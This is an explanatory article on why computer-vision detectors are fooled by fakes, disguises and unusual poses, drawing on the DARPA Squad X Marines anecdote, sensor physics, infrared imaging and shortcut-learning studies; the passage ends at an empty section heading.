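# Why machine vision is fooled by fake and unusual scenes

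## What counts as an unusual scene, and how a vision system reads it

Machine vision is the use of computers to work out what an image shows, such as whether a pedestrian is standing in front of a car or whether a scan contains a tumour. Most systems learn to do this from large collections of photographs that people have labelled. They do it well on similar photographs but less well on unusual scenes. Some of these are staged scenes, which are physical arrangements made to look like something else, such as a cardboard cutout of a tree, a wall painted as open road or a decoy tank. Others are genuine scenes with an ordinary object in a position that photographs seldom show.

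A much-repeated case comes from the US military. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), a book on AI and national power, the former Pentagon analyst Paul Scharre describes a test in Squad X, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The programme's goal was a machine that would warn an infantry squad of people approaching. Marines spent six days walking around in front of a robot to supply training data. On the seventh day, the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle while eight Marines tried to get close enough to touch it. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up giggling under a cardboard box, and one held the branches of a fir tree in front of him. The software detected none of the eight because, according to Scharre, "the AI had been trained to detect humans walking".

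This anecdote clearly illustrates a type of failure, but the evidence behind it is thin and gives almost no indication of how often such failures happen. Scharre heard it from Phil Root, who managed Squad X, and DARPA published no error rates. Neither DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018) nor its *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) mentions the game. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* gives methods for only five of the eight Marines. Its headline refers to a camera but the passages it quotes refer to a robot, so even the type of sensor is uncertain. WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023) also changes the metres to yards. In Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023), a DARPA spokesperson called the episode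 an early prototype test and said that the next experiment had gone better than expected in a much harder setting, but gave no figures. Scharre himself told Task & Purpose that the result was no guide to what AI could do in 2023, and it is a poorer guide now.

### From light to a labelled box

A camera chip is a grid of cells that measure how much light arrives, largely regardless of its colour. To get colour, manufacturers lay a mosaic of tiny filters over the grid, usually half of them green, a quarter red and a quarter blue. Each cell then measures one colour, and software estimates the other two from the cells around it. Every pixel ends up with three numbers, for red, green and blue, commonly between 0 and 255. A patch of leaf might be (70, 110, 45).

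Each of those numbers is a total over many wavelengths. If $L(\lambda)$ is the light reaching a cell at wavelength $\lambda$, and $S_R(\lambda)$ is the sensitivity of a cell behind a red filter, the red value is roughly

$$R = \int L(\lambda)\, S_R(\lambda)\, d\lambda,$$

and the green and blue values work the same way. A whole spectrum goes in and three totals come out. Green paint and a green leaf can therefore reflect rather different light and still produce the same three numbers. Distance and material leave a trace in the image only so far as they alter these totals.

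A neural network can be thought of as a very long formula that turns an image's pixel values into scores for different labels. Its many adjustable numbers, called weights, start out random. Developers run images with labels such as "person" or "tree" through the formula, compute the loss, which measures how far the scores are from the correct labels, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough rounds, the formula gives the correct labels high scores on the training images and may do the same on new images of the same sort. Nothing in this procedure specifies what a person is, so the network can use any pixel pattern that predicts the label, including a shortcut, which is a pattern that happens to hold in the training images but fails elsewhere.

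A detector locates objects in an image as well as labeling them. It returns a list of rectangles, each with a label and a confidence between 0 and 1, such as "person, 0.93". The developer sets a threshold, perhaps 0.5, and the system discards every rectangle with a lower confidence. A Marine in mid-somersault might get a rectangle with a confidence of 0.2, and the squad would then receive no warning.

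A detector's confidence score is easy to misread because it comes from the same formula as the answer, fitted to the same training images. On images like those, developers can check whether answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right about nine times in ten, and adjust the scores if they are not. On new kinds of images, the scores may not match that rate, and a detector can give a cardboard tree 0.97. LaValle, in *Filtering and Planning in Information Spaces*, a tutorial on sensors for robots, points out that if a detector can both raise false alarms and miss things, a single answer from it rules nothing out. Interpreting the answer requires the rate of each error, and the Squad X story doesn't give those rates.

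The somersaults are an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a system's training and those it encounters in use. Formally, the training examples come from a probability distribution $p_{\text{train}}(x, y)$ over images $x$ and correct labels $y$, the examples in use come from $p_{\text{use}}(x, y)$, and the two distributions differ. Developers usually estimate accuracy on images held out from the original collection, so the estimate describes only $p_{\text{train}}$. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, warn that error on such held-out data need not reveal how a system will fail. Distribution shift is hard to avoid when the subject is people. Root told Scharre that a tank looks like a tank even when it moves, whereas a person looks different walking, standing or carrying a weapon. The six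 days of walking in the training data covered only a small part of that range.

### Fakes, disguises and rarities

A vision system can mistake a fake for the real thing. Shown the cardboard tree, for example, the detector reports a tree where there is only printed board. Researchers have produced the same error in cars. Schneier's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* quotes a press report that an image of a stop sign, shown on a digital billboard for 0.42 seconds, reliably tricked a Tesla.

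The Marines exploited the opposite error, in which a system misses a real thing because it is in disguise or moves oddly.

Other unusual scenes are genuine but rare. *Neural Networks Easily Fooled by Common Objects Seen from New Angles* (Kunz, 2019) describes work by Adobe and Auburn University in which networks failed on school buses, firetrucks and motor scooters that lay on their sides or pointed upward. Gilmer and colleagues mention stop signs blown over by the wind and pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs printed on them, which are a sort of unintentional fake.

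These cases differ in how and why the scene came about, which the pixels don't show. A stop sign flat on the ground looks the same whether a storm or a vandal put it there, and a Marine somersaulting to avoid detection looks like anyone else in the same rare pose. The distinction still matters because fixing one problem can make another worse. Lowering the detector's threshold would catch more disguised Marines, but it would also cause more false detections from cardboard trees.

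None of this requires an adversarial attack, in the sense of an input that somebody has optimised to make a model err. In the standard version the attacker starts from an image $x$ with correct label $y$ and searches for a small change $\delta$ that drives up the model's loss $L$ as far as possible:

$$\delta_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p < \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x + \delta,\, y),$$

where $\epsilon$ caps the size of the change. With a small enough cap, a person typically cannot tell the altered image from the original. The search calls for a copy of the model, or a stand-in for it, or at least the chance to put many test images to it and see the answers. The Marines, so far as anyone has reported, optimised nothing. They had watched the training and they guessed.

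Definitions of "adversarial example" vary. Gilmer and colleagues use a broader one that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, which would include the cardboard box. MIT Technology Review's *A new set of images that fool AI could help make it more hacker proof* (2019) reports that Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, compiled a set of "natural" adversarial examples, with no noise pattern laid over the pictures. The narrow sense is more useful here because the defences differ. Making a model resist tiny changes to pixels does not help it detect a man under a box. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar complaint about research on stop signs. They point out that knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle, while a subtle alteration takes expertise and may not work on the system in the car.

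### Same readings, same answer

Some errors are beyond the reach of any training. LaValle supplies the formal version. Let $X$ be the set of possible states of the world and $Y$ the set of possible readings, so that a sensor is a function $h: X \to Y$. The states that produce a given reading $y$ form the set

$$h^{-1}(y) = \{x \in X \mid h(x) = y\},$$

and the sensor cannot separate the members of that set. Now add a vision program, which is a further function $f$ that receives the reading and nothing else. If $h(x_1) = h(x_2)$, then $f(h(x_1)) = f(h(x_2))$. Two scenes that give identical readings get identical answers. The argument places no condition on $f$, so it covers a network of any size after any amount of training. (A program that draws random numbers may vary its answers, but it gives both scenes the same chance of each one.)

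More accurate measurement does not remove the problem. In *Sensing and Filtering*, LaValle (2012) treats this kind of uncertainty as fundamental and separate from noise. His example is the pad at the entrance to a parking garage, which detects very reliably that a car has driven over it but doesn't identify the car or measure its speed.

"Readings" must mean everything the program receives. A box with Marines under it and an empty box can look identical in a single frame, but over a minute of video they differ because the box with Marines under it moves toward the robot. Only a program that compares frames can use that difference. A microphone would also have helped, because the Marines were giggling. LaValle treats two sensors together as a single sensor that returns both readings, $h_3(x) = (h_1(x), h_2(x))$. This combined sensor gives the same reading for two states only when each of its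 parts does. Adding a sensor therefore never reduces the available information, but it helps distinguish two scenes only if it responds differently to them.

"Tree" is still a reasonable answer under this principle. If 999 of every thousand scenes that produce a certain reading contain real trees, a program that has to choose should choose "tree", and it will be wrong about one scene in every thousand.

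This principle explains only part of the cardboard tree's success, because it covers only perfect fakes, and whether a cutout is a perfect fake can depend on its distance from the camera. Suppose the cutout carries a life-size photograph of a tree and faces the camera. If the camera spreads 1,920 pixels over a 96-degree view, each pixel covers a twentieth of a degree, which at 100 metres is a patch about 9 centimetres wide. Bark and leaf edges blur into a few averages at that distance, and a good cutout may well produce the same pixel values as a real tree. At 5 metres, each pixel covers less than half a centimetre, and the flat sheen of the print and the cut edge of the board begin to show. If the camera moves a step to the side, the near branches of a real tree slide across the far ones, while the cutout shifts as one sheet.

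The principle applies only when the readings are identical. If they differ at all, the program could tell the two scenes apart, and whether it does depends on how its developers built and trained it. Assuming the robot carried an ordinary camera, the somersaulting Marines are an example of this, because a man somersaulting for 300 metres changes a great many pixels. Scharre notes that a human would easily have seen through the trick.

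### Four explanations

When a detector labels the cardboard tree as a tree, the sensor is one of several possible causes. Its red, green and blue totals may not distinguish leaves from printed board. In that case, the solution is to add hardware, either a sensor that records light people can't see or one that measures distance.

If the readings do contain the difference, the problem is probably in the training data. Training on thousands of trees and no cutouts doesn't teach a network to use the cut edge or the flat sheen, just as six days of walking didn't teach the Squad X software to respond to somersaults. The developers should then add pictures of fakes, disguises and odd poses.

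More pictures will not help, however, if the people labelling them fall for the same fake. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, an online essay on AI alignment, describes a hypothetical fake tree that the human judge cannot tell from a real one. A program that learns to predict the judge's verdicts will call the fake a tree, and its training will treat that answer as correct. On this account, the labels need a better source than a glance at the photograph, such as somebody who has touched the bark.

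The last explanation is that the system answers even when its sensors, data or labels fall short, as they always will somewhere. An ordinary detector assigns each part of the image to one of its classes or to the background, and cannot register that the scene resembles nothing in its training. The change would be to add a separate check for unfamiliar scenes and a safe response when it fires, such as slowing down or asking a person. Such a check might have flagged the somersaults, but it could not catch a perfect fake, because the fake produces the same sensor readings as an ordinary tree.

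## The case that the sensor is at fault

Manufacturers design colour cameras to take pictures that look right to people, so the cameras split light into roughly the same three broad bands as the human eye. This design is poorly suited to a robot that has to distinguish a tree from a picture of one. Whoever prints or paints a fake adjusts it until it looks right to people, so it will tend to produce the right pixel values too. On this view, the camera has lost the difference between a real leaf and a fake one before any software runs, and the remedy is a sensor that records light people can't see.

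### Different light, same three numbers

A surface reflects a fraction $\rho(\lambda)$ of the incoming light $E(\lambda)$, so the light that reaches the camera is $L(\lambda) = E(\lambda)\,\rho(\lambda)$. With $S_R(\lambda)$ again the sensitivity of a cell behind a red filter, two surfaces give the same red value whenever

$$\int E(\lambda)\,\big(\rho_1(\lambda)-\rho_2(\lambda)\big)\,S_R(\lambda)\,d\lambda = 0.$$

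This doesn't require $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ to be equal. One surface can reflect more than the other at some wavelengths and less at others, as long as the differences cancel in the weighted sum. Suppose the light is equally bright at every wavelength and the red cell responds to just three wavelengths, with weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. A surface that reflects 20%, 40% and 20% at those wavelengths gives 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.30. A surface that reflects 40%, 20% and 40% gives 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.30.

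Colour scientists call this metamerism. For a full colour match the cancellation has to work in the red, green and blue channels at once, but a real spectrum leaves plenty of room for that. Fu, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Data-Driven Spectral Reconstruction*, worked with images that record 31 wavelengths per pixel. A colour camera reduces those 31 numbers to three, which leaves 28 independent ways to change the spectrum without changing the pixel. Their recipe for making such pairs splits a spectrum $S$ into a part $S^*$ that determines the colour and a remainder $B$ that adds exactly zero to all three channels. Every spectrum of the form

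$$S' = S^* + \alpha B$$

then has the same colour, whatever the value of $\alpha$ (within limits, since no surface can send back a negative amount of light).

Near-matches also occur with real objects. Fu and colleagues point to an older set of laboratory images that includes a real red pepper beside a fake one. At the two points they sampled, the pixel values are (86, 21, 10) and (86, 21, 8), although the spectra differ substantially at the red end. Noise or image compression could hide the difference of 2 in the blue channel.

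A cheaper alternative to new hardware is to have a network estimate the full spectrum from the three colour values. *Hyperspectral recovery from RGB images using Gaussian Processes* (2018) gives two reasons this could work. Natural spectra are fairly regular, so eight characteristic spectra are enough to represent 1,257 standard colour chips well. Metamers are also rare in natural scenes, occurring in between one in a million and one in ten thousand pairs of surfaces.

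The rarity figure is correct but measures the wrong thing. *Frequency of metamerism in natural scenes* (Foster, Amano and colleagues, 2006) sampled 3,000 pixels from each of 50 outdoor scenes in Portugal, about 4.5 million pairs per scene, and counted the metamers, pairs that would look the same under one kind of daylight and different under another. It found the same tiny proportions, but most pairs of surfaces look nothing like each other to begin with. Among pairs that already looked alike, between 1% and 10% were metamers. This second figure is the relevant one for a fake, because its maker has already matched the colours. It is probably still too low, since it covers only differences that a change of daylight would reveal to the eye and excludes surfaces that match across the visible band and differ only in infrared.

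When Fu and colleagues tried the software approach on the peppers, a network trained on a much larger collection predicted almost identical spectra for the real pepper and the fake, and both predictions were wrong. They suspect that such networks do well on standard tests by relying on the content of the scene, so that anything pepper-shaped gets the spectrum of a pepper. If that's right, the method is useless against staged scenes, because it only works if objects are what they appear to be.

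### Leaves, paint and wartime film

Living leaves differ from most imitations in the near-infrared, just beyond the red end of the visible band. Chlorophyll absorbs most of the red light that hits a leaf. It reflects slightly more of the green, and according to *Optimum Methods for Using Infrared-Sensitive Color Films* (Fritz, 1967), that small difference is enough to make foliage look green. Beyond about 700 nanometres, chlorophyll absorbs very little, so light bounces between the cell walls and air pockets inside the leaf, and much of it comes back out.

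The brightness therefore depends on the leaf's structure as well as its pigment. Cochrane, in *False-Color Film Fails in Practice* (1968), which defends infrared film despite its title, notes that lichens contain chlorophyll but have a much simpler structure, and they didn't show the infrared colour of leaves in his photographs. Conifer needles, with their tightly packed cells, are generally darker in infrared than broad leaves. Modern measurements also show a large contrast between leaves' brightness in infrared and in visible light. In *Self-supervised Learning for Hyperspectral Images of Trees* (2025), most leaf pixels had a brightness above 2,500 at 780 nanometres and below 1,000 at 600 nanometres, in the instrument's own units. Some grass pixels had similar brightness, so the researchers needed further tests to isolate the trees.

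Kodak turned this contrast into a military product during the Second World War. Walter Clark, who worked on it, recalled that the idea began with two colleagues in London who imagined a camera that split the scene into two colours (quoted in Williams and Williams, *Reflected infrared photography*). Kodak's American laboratory applied the idea to film with several layers, one of them sensitive to infrared. According to *Color and False-Color Films for Aerial Photography* (Tarkington and Sorem, 1963), Kodak supplied the film to Allied forces from 1942, after military and scientific staff compared two-colour and three-colour versions side by side and chose the three-colour one.

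Fritz explains the film as normal colour film shifted one step along the spectrum. A yellow filter over the lens keeps out blue light. Green light produces blue in the finished picture, red light produces green, and infrared produces red. A living tree comes out red because it reflects more infrared than green or red light. Green paint that looks the same as the tree to the eye but absorbs infrared comes out a dull blue.

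The film also revealed dead vegetation. Cochrane reports that the dead branches and foliage that soldiers used to hide equipment often came out blue-green. He describes two tussocks of grass that looked equally brown on ordinary colour film. On the infrared film, one was straw-coloured and the other, which was still alive, was faintly pink.

Much of this history comes from Kodak's own staff, and it describes colours rather than success rates. Tarkington and Sorem, for instance, don't say how many hidden positions the film revealed or missed. The advantage was also temporary. By 1968, Cochrane was reporting paints that closely matched the spectrum of living plants, and PVC plastics whose spectrum was almost identical.

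The film would probably not have helped against the Marine with the fir branches, either. Cochrane's observations of damaged pines suggest the colour depends partly on how long ago the damage happened, so a branch cut that morning may well look alive. In that case, a near-infrared camera would correctly record fir needles but still not show the Marine behind them.

### The cardboard tree, band by band

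The usual way to turn the leaf's contrast into a single number is the normalised difference vegetation index, or NDVI:

$$\text{NDVI} = \frac{\text{NIR} - \text{red}}{\text{NIR} + \text{red}},$$

where NIR and red are the fractions of near-infrared and red light that a surface reflects. The index runs from −1 to 1. Crop researchers use it to find vegetation and judge its condition, as in *Performance evaluation of super-resolution techniques for characterization and phenotyping of commodity crops* (2026). Dividing by the sum makes it less sensitive to the amount of light. If a shadow halves both readings, the index stays the same.

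A typical leaf reflects about 5% of red light and 50% of near-infrared, so its NDVI is (0.50 − 0.05)/(0.50 + 0.05), or 0.82. A green paint that also reflects 5% of red light but only 7% of near-infrared has an NDVI of 0.02/0.12, or 0.17. A camera with one extra band, in the near-infrared, could easily tell the leaf from the paint, even if their visible colours matched perfectly.

The cardboard tree is harder to detect. Paper and cardboard tend to be bright in near-infrared, and many coloured printing inks are nearly transparent there. Green ink would then absorb red light, as chlorophyll does, while near-infrared passes through it and reflects off the board. If the printed board reflects 5% of red and 60% of near-infrared, its NDVI is 0.55/0.65, or 0.85, slightly higher than the leaf's. These are assumed values, and the result depends on the ink. Black inks that contain carbon also absorb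 infrared, so a tree printed with a lot of black might be detectable. Relying on NDVI would require measuring the actual board.

Longer wavelengths offer another test, because leaves are full of water and dry cardboard is not. Water absorbs more strongly as the wavelength increases. Fritz found that a foot of water had an optical density of 0.06 for the film's red-sensitive layer and 0.22 for its infrared layer, which works out at a loss of about 13% of the red light and 40% of the near-infrared. In the short-wave infrared the absorption is far stronger, and a thin leaf holds enough water to look dark near 1,450 nanometres. A second index can compare that band with the near-infrared:

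$$W = \frac{\text{NIR} - \text{SWIR}}{\text{NIR} + \text{SWIR}}.$$

The table works through both indices with plausible but assumed reflectances.

| Surface | Red | NIR | SWIR (1,450 nm) | NDVI | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living leaf | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Green paint, dark in infrared | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Printed cardboard, dry | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
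| Printed cardboard, soaked | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The water band separates the dry cardboard from the leaf, but cardboard wet from rain also contains water, and on these numbers it passes both tests.

A thermal camera, which records the radiation that objects emit because of their temperature, could also help tell a leaf from a sheet of board. In strong sun, a leaf cools itself by evaporating water, and air flows around it on all sides. Board has no water supply and will often get hotter. A near-infrared camera could not pick up this difference. Fritz reports that an object had to reach 650°F, about 340°C, before it registered on the film by its own radiation, and then only with a 15-minute exposure. After dark or under thick cloud, leaf and board both approach air temperature, so the contrast fades. The Marine with the branches is easier for a thermal camera to detect than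 the cardboard tree, since a person is usually warmer than a fir.

### Tests on fake plants and fake faces

*Broadband Hyperspectral 3D Imaging using Dispersed Structured Light* (Shin, Moon and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct recent demonstration. Its system measures distance, as well as reflectance from 450 to 1,500 nanometres. A prism splits a halogen lamp's light into its wavelengths, a moving mirror sweeps them across the scene, and two cameras record the result, one in visible and near-infrared light and the other in short-wave infrared. One scene contains a real plant and an artificial one that look similar in visible light, but the real plant is clearly brighter in the near- and short-wave infrared.

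That supports the basic claim, but it is one scene with one fake plant, and it yields no error rate. The result also depends on the material. This artificial plant was dark in infrared, like the wartime paint, but Cochrane's PVC plastics were not, and a printed tree may not be either. In the same scene, the fine print and security patterns on a 20-euro banknote fade out in the short-wave infrared. This fits the idea that infrared can pass through ink, although banknote printers choose their inks with unusual care and a cardboard tree may use different ones. Another of their tests confirms the problem with rain, since soaked materials turned dark in infrared and stayed dark out to the longest wavelengths.

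Studies of face recognition report error rates. The staged scene in these studies is a photograph, screen or mask that someone presents to a camera to pass as another person. For *Does complimentary information from multispectral imaging improve face presentation attack detection?* (2023), Vetrekar, Ramachandra and colleagues photographed 145 people in nine narrow bands between 530 and 1,000 nanometres. They also photographed prints from two printers, portraits on four screens, and two kinds of rigid mask. They then tested their software on a category of fake it had not been trained on. To test it on masks, for example, they trained it only on prints and screens.

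They compared two ways of using the nine bands. In score fusion, a separate classifier scores each band and the software adds up the nine scores. In image fusion, the software blends the nine images into one and judges the blend. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error at the threshold where the share of fakes accepted equals the share of real faces rejected. Guessing would give 50%.

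| Fake | Score fusion | Image fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Laser print | 3.1% | 50% |
| Inkjet print | 0.5% | 50% |
| Coloured mask | 0.0% | 14.8% |
| White mask | 0.02% | 9.7% |
| iMac screen | 6.9% | 31.9% |
| Dell screen | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| iPad screen | 9.0% | 28.8% |
| Samsung phone | 0.6% | 30.1% |

With score fusion, the system made few errors on masks and prints, including a flat printed photograph, the fake most like the cardboard tree. It did much worse on the Dell screen, where a threshold that let through only 5% of the fakes would have rejected about 72% of real faces.

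The failure on screens is odd, because a screen should be the easiest fake to catch. Vetrekar and colleagues explain that screens emit no light in several of the infrared bands, which left those images weak and noisy. But that darkness should have exposed the fake, since a real face doesn't go black in infrared. The software probably missed this because it compares each pixel with its neighbours and keeps only which of them is brighter, discarding the overall brightness that the sensor had recorded. Image fusion also suggests that the processing is at fault, since it started from the same nine bands and did no better than guessing on prints.

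The experiment can't show whether the extra bands helped. Vetrekar and colleagues conclude that their results demonstrate the value of multispectral imaging, but they don't report how the same software performs with the visible bands alone. It might have detected the masks just as well with only those three bands. The test conditions were also easy. All the photographs were taken in controlled settings, the masks were rigid, and the collection included mask images for only 18 people.

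*RealSeal* (Radharapu and Krishna, 2024) proposes extending this sort of check from faces to whole scenes. The camera would record depth with infrared beams, along with temperature, sound and its own movement. A model would turn these readings into a realism score, which the camera would attach to the picture with a cryptographic signature. If somebody filmed a politician on a large screen, the depth map would be flat and the temperature might be suspiciously uniform. The signature would show that nobody had altered the picture or its score afterwards, but not that the score was right, and the paper offers no experiments to test the score's accuracy. The readings also wouldn't reveal that a real person was playing a false role, and Radharapu and Krishna concede that some staged scenes, such as those with body doubles or masks of famous people, are out of scope.

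### Outside the laboratory

Cost depends heavily on the infrared band. Near-infrared is cheap because ordinary silicon chips already respond to it, up to about 1,000 nanometres. Most colour cameras have a filter to block it, but a manufacturer can add a second camera without one. Short-wave infrared, the band that distinguishes dry cardboard from a leaf, needs a chip made of another material, usually indium gallium arsenide, and such cameras cost a good deal more.

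Speed and resolution suffer too. Shin and colleagues need about four minutes to capture a scene, and nothing in it may move during that time. A detector that uses only two or three fixed bands would be much faster. If a manufacturer fits all the bands onto one chip, however, each added filter leaves fewer cells for the others, and the picture in each band gets coarser. Lenses also focus different wavelengths at different distances. Shin and colleagues had to sharpen their blurred bands with software, using the sharper ones as a guide. They warn that this can introduce errors where the bands differ, and a fake would show up in those same places.

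A coarser picture is sometimes more useful. Fritz describes cases where infrared film showed diseased trees clearly from the air but not from the ground. Close up, the brightness of each leaf varied so much with its angle to the sun that it hid the difference between diseased and healthy trees. From far away, the leaves blur together and the film records their average brightness, which makes the difference visible. A robot a few metres from a tree has the same problem as the camera on the ground.

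Lighting is another problem for near-infrared cameras, which need their own lamp at night. By day, shadows slightly change NDVI, which cancels them out only if they dim both bands equally. They don't, because light from a blue sky contains relatively less infrared than direct sunlight. Fritz had trouble recording sunlit leaves and the shade beneath them in one photograph. He adds that a plant's reflectance changes with the season, the age of the leaf, and the water and minerals in the soil. A system that accepts a tree only if it has a leaf-like NDVI would reject a bare oak in January.

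The scarcity of training data may be the hardest of these problems to fix. Fu and colleagues list four of the main public collections of spectral images, which contain 32, 201, 409 and 1,000 images, while collections of ordinary colour photographs contain millions of images. The spectral collections also aren't very varied. When Fu and colleagues halved the training images for one leading network, the average angle between its predicted spectra and the true ones did not change, which suggests that the discarded half added little new information. The same network design did much worse when they trained it on one collection and tested it on another. On one test collection, the average angle was 0.37 radians, compared with 0.06 when the network was trained on that collection's own images.

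The images in those four collections also record nothing beyond 700 nanometres, where the near-infrared begins, so they miss the light that distinguishes a leaf from green paint. Developers who gave the Squad X robot an infrared camera would have to gather most of their training images themselves.

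## The case that the training data are at fault

The argument that the training data are at fault starts from the claim that an ordinary photograph usually contains enough information to identify what it shows, but the software has not learned to use it. If so, adding an infrared camera is unnecessary. The main evidence is that people can identify objects from the same photographs. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid workers to photograph household objects in odd positions. In a small preliminary trial, people identified about 95% of the objects. ResNet-152, a well-known network from 2016, got 29% right, even on the kinds of object it already had labels for. The photographs contained enough information for people, so the camera can't explain most of that gap. This argument applies to most scenes that are merely rare, but not to fakes good enough to fool people.

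### How an average hides the exceptions

Training adjusts a network $f$ to reduce its average loss over $n$ labelled images:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

To keep the arithmetic simple, let $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that $\hat{R}$ is the share of images the network gets wrong. If a fraction $r$ of the images are unusual, the average splits into two parts:

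$$\hat{R}(f) = (1-r)\,\hat{R}_{\text{usual}}(f) + r\,\hat{R}_{\text{unusual}}(f).$$

With $r = 0.01$, a network that fails on every unusual image loses only one percentage point.

Suppose the task is to say whether a photograph contains a cow, and there are 10,000 training photographs. Of these, 9,900 show both a cow and grass, or neither. The other 100 show either a cow on a beach or a pasture with no cow. One possible rule is to answer "cow" whenever there is grass. Another rule uses the shape of the animal and is right for 98.5% of the photographs in each group, because some cows are far away or half hidden.

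| Rule | 9,900 usual images | 100 unusual images | All 10,000 | After adding 400 unusual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 100% | 0% | 99% | 95.2% |
| Shape | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Training on the original 10,000 photographs favours the grass rule, which fails for a cow on a beach. Testing on new photographs from the same source would not reveal the problem, because the grass rule would score about 99% on those too. Real networks combine many features rather than choosing one rule, and the usual loss functions penalise confident mistakes more heavily. A large network may therefore also get the 100 exceptions right, but it can do so by memorising those photographs, which does not help it recognise cows in new beach photographs.

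Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, produced this kind of shortcut on purpose. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when position gave no clue, because it had learned to tell stars from moons by where they were rather than what they looked like. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken this shortcut. Learning the shortcut therefore depended on the network's design as well as the data.

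### Backgrounds, textures, poses and neighbours

Camera traps, which take a picture when triggered by an animal's heat or movement, are good for studying backgrounds because each camera stays in one place. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a network on photographs from ten sites, then tested it on photographs taken at those sites on other days and on photographs from nine new sites. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones, although the mix of species was similar overall.

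They then repeated the test with pictures cropped to the animal. The error rates fell to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones, so removing most of the background helped a great deal, but the rate was still more than twice as high at new sites. Lighting and camera angle also changed between sites, and cropping doesn't remove those differences. Beery and colleagues illustrate the background problem with a photograph of a cow on a beach. A commercial labelling service included "water", "beach" and "seashore" in its top five labels, but not "cow".

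Texture can act as a shortcut too. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They tested people and four networks on these pictures. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the surface, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard network, and 17.2% to 42.9% for the other three.

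The same researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that the surface no longer predicted the label. After training on the repainted pictures, ResNet-50's answer matched the shape 81% of the time. This is strong evidence that the data are at fault, because the network's design stayed the same. However, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of picture, and then on the ordinary ones alone, raised it to 76.7%.

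Relying on shape would not expose the cardboard tree, however, because its outline and printed surface both match a real tree's. It might help detect the Marine behind the fir branches, if enough of his outline showed.

The school buses lying on their sides that Kunz described come from a study of viewpoint, *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), by Alcorn, Li and colleagues. They used graphics software to draw 3D models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles, against a plain background. In views typical of ImageNet, the network Inception-v3 got 83.23% of the pictures right. In random poses, its median accuracy per object was 3.09%. This drop overstates the effect of rotation, because the random poses also varied the object's distance and position, and most of the correct answers came when the object was close to the camera. Still, turning an object by about 10 degrees was sometimes enough to cause an error.

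Neighbouring objects affect detectors as well. For *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it into various places in a picture of a living room. The detector sometimes missed the elephant and once called it a chair. It also stopped detecting a cup and some books, and relabelled a chair as a couch. In a larger test on 29 images, a pasted object changed the detection of other objects in 20.6% of positions. Much of this happened because the pasted object covered something, and the figure was only 4.5% where it covered nothing.

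Unfamiliar combinations of objects only partly explain the errors. Pasting also creates unnaturally sharp edges, and Rosenfeld and colleagues saw similar errors when they copied an object to another place in its own photograph. In another example, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blanking out everything outside the rectangle around the cat did not change the label, but when they also blanked out the background inside the rectangle, it changed to "cat".

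### The tank story

The most famous example of a shortcut probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army has researchers train a network to find camouflaged tanks among trees. The network classifies every held-out photograph correctly, but does no better than chance in the Army's own tests. The researchers realise that they photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

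The writer Gwern Branwen collected versions of the story for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no primary source for it. The versions also contradict each other. In one, the network learns the angle of the shadows, because the photographer took the tank pictures in the morning and the others after lunch. In another, the two rolls of film were developed differently. In a version close to the cardboard tree, which the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles told in 2006, the network has to tell real tanks from plywood cutouts and learns to detect clouds instead. Branwen thinks the story probably grew out of a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked researchers at a conference in the 1960s. Fredkin was only speculating about a possible flaw, and the researchers had chosen their training pictures in a way that avoided it.

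Branwen also corrects a similar story about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The network existed, but its developers had made it bad on purpose to see whether people would notice. Branwen accepts that biased data cause real problems, but thinks the tank story exaggerates them and that writers should use documented cases instead. Geirhos and colleagues' 2020 review gives one from medicine. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

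### Two hard tests and their present scores

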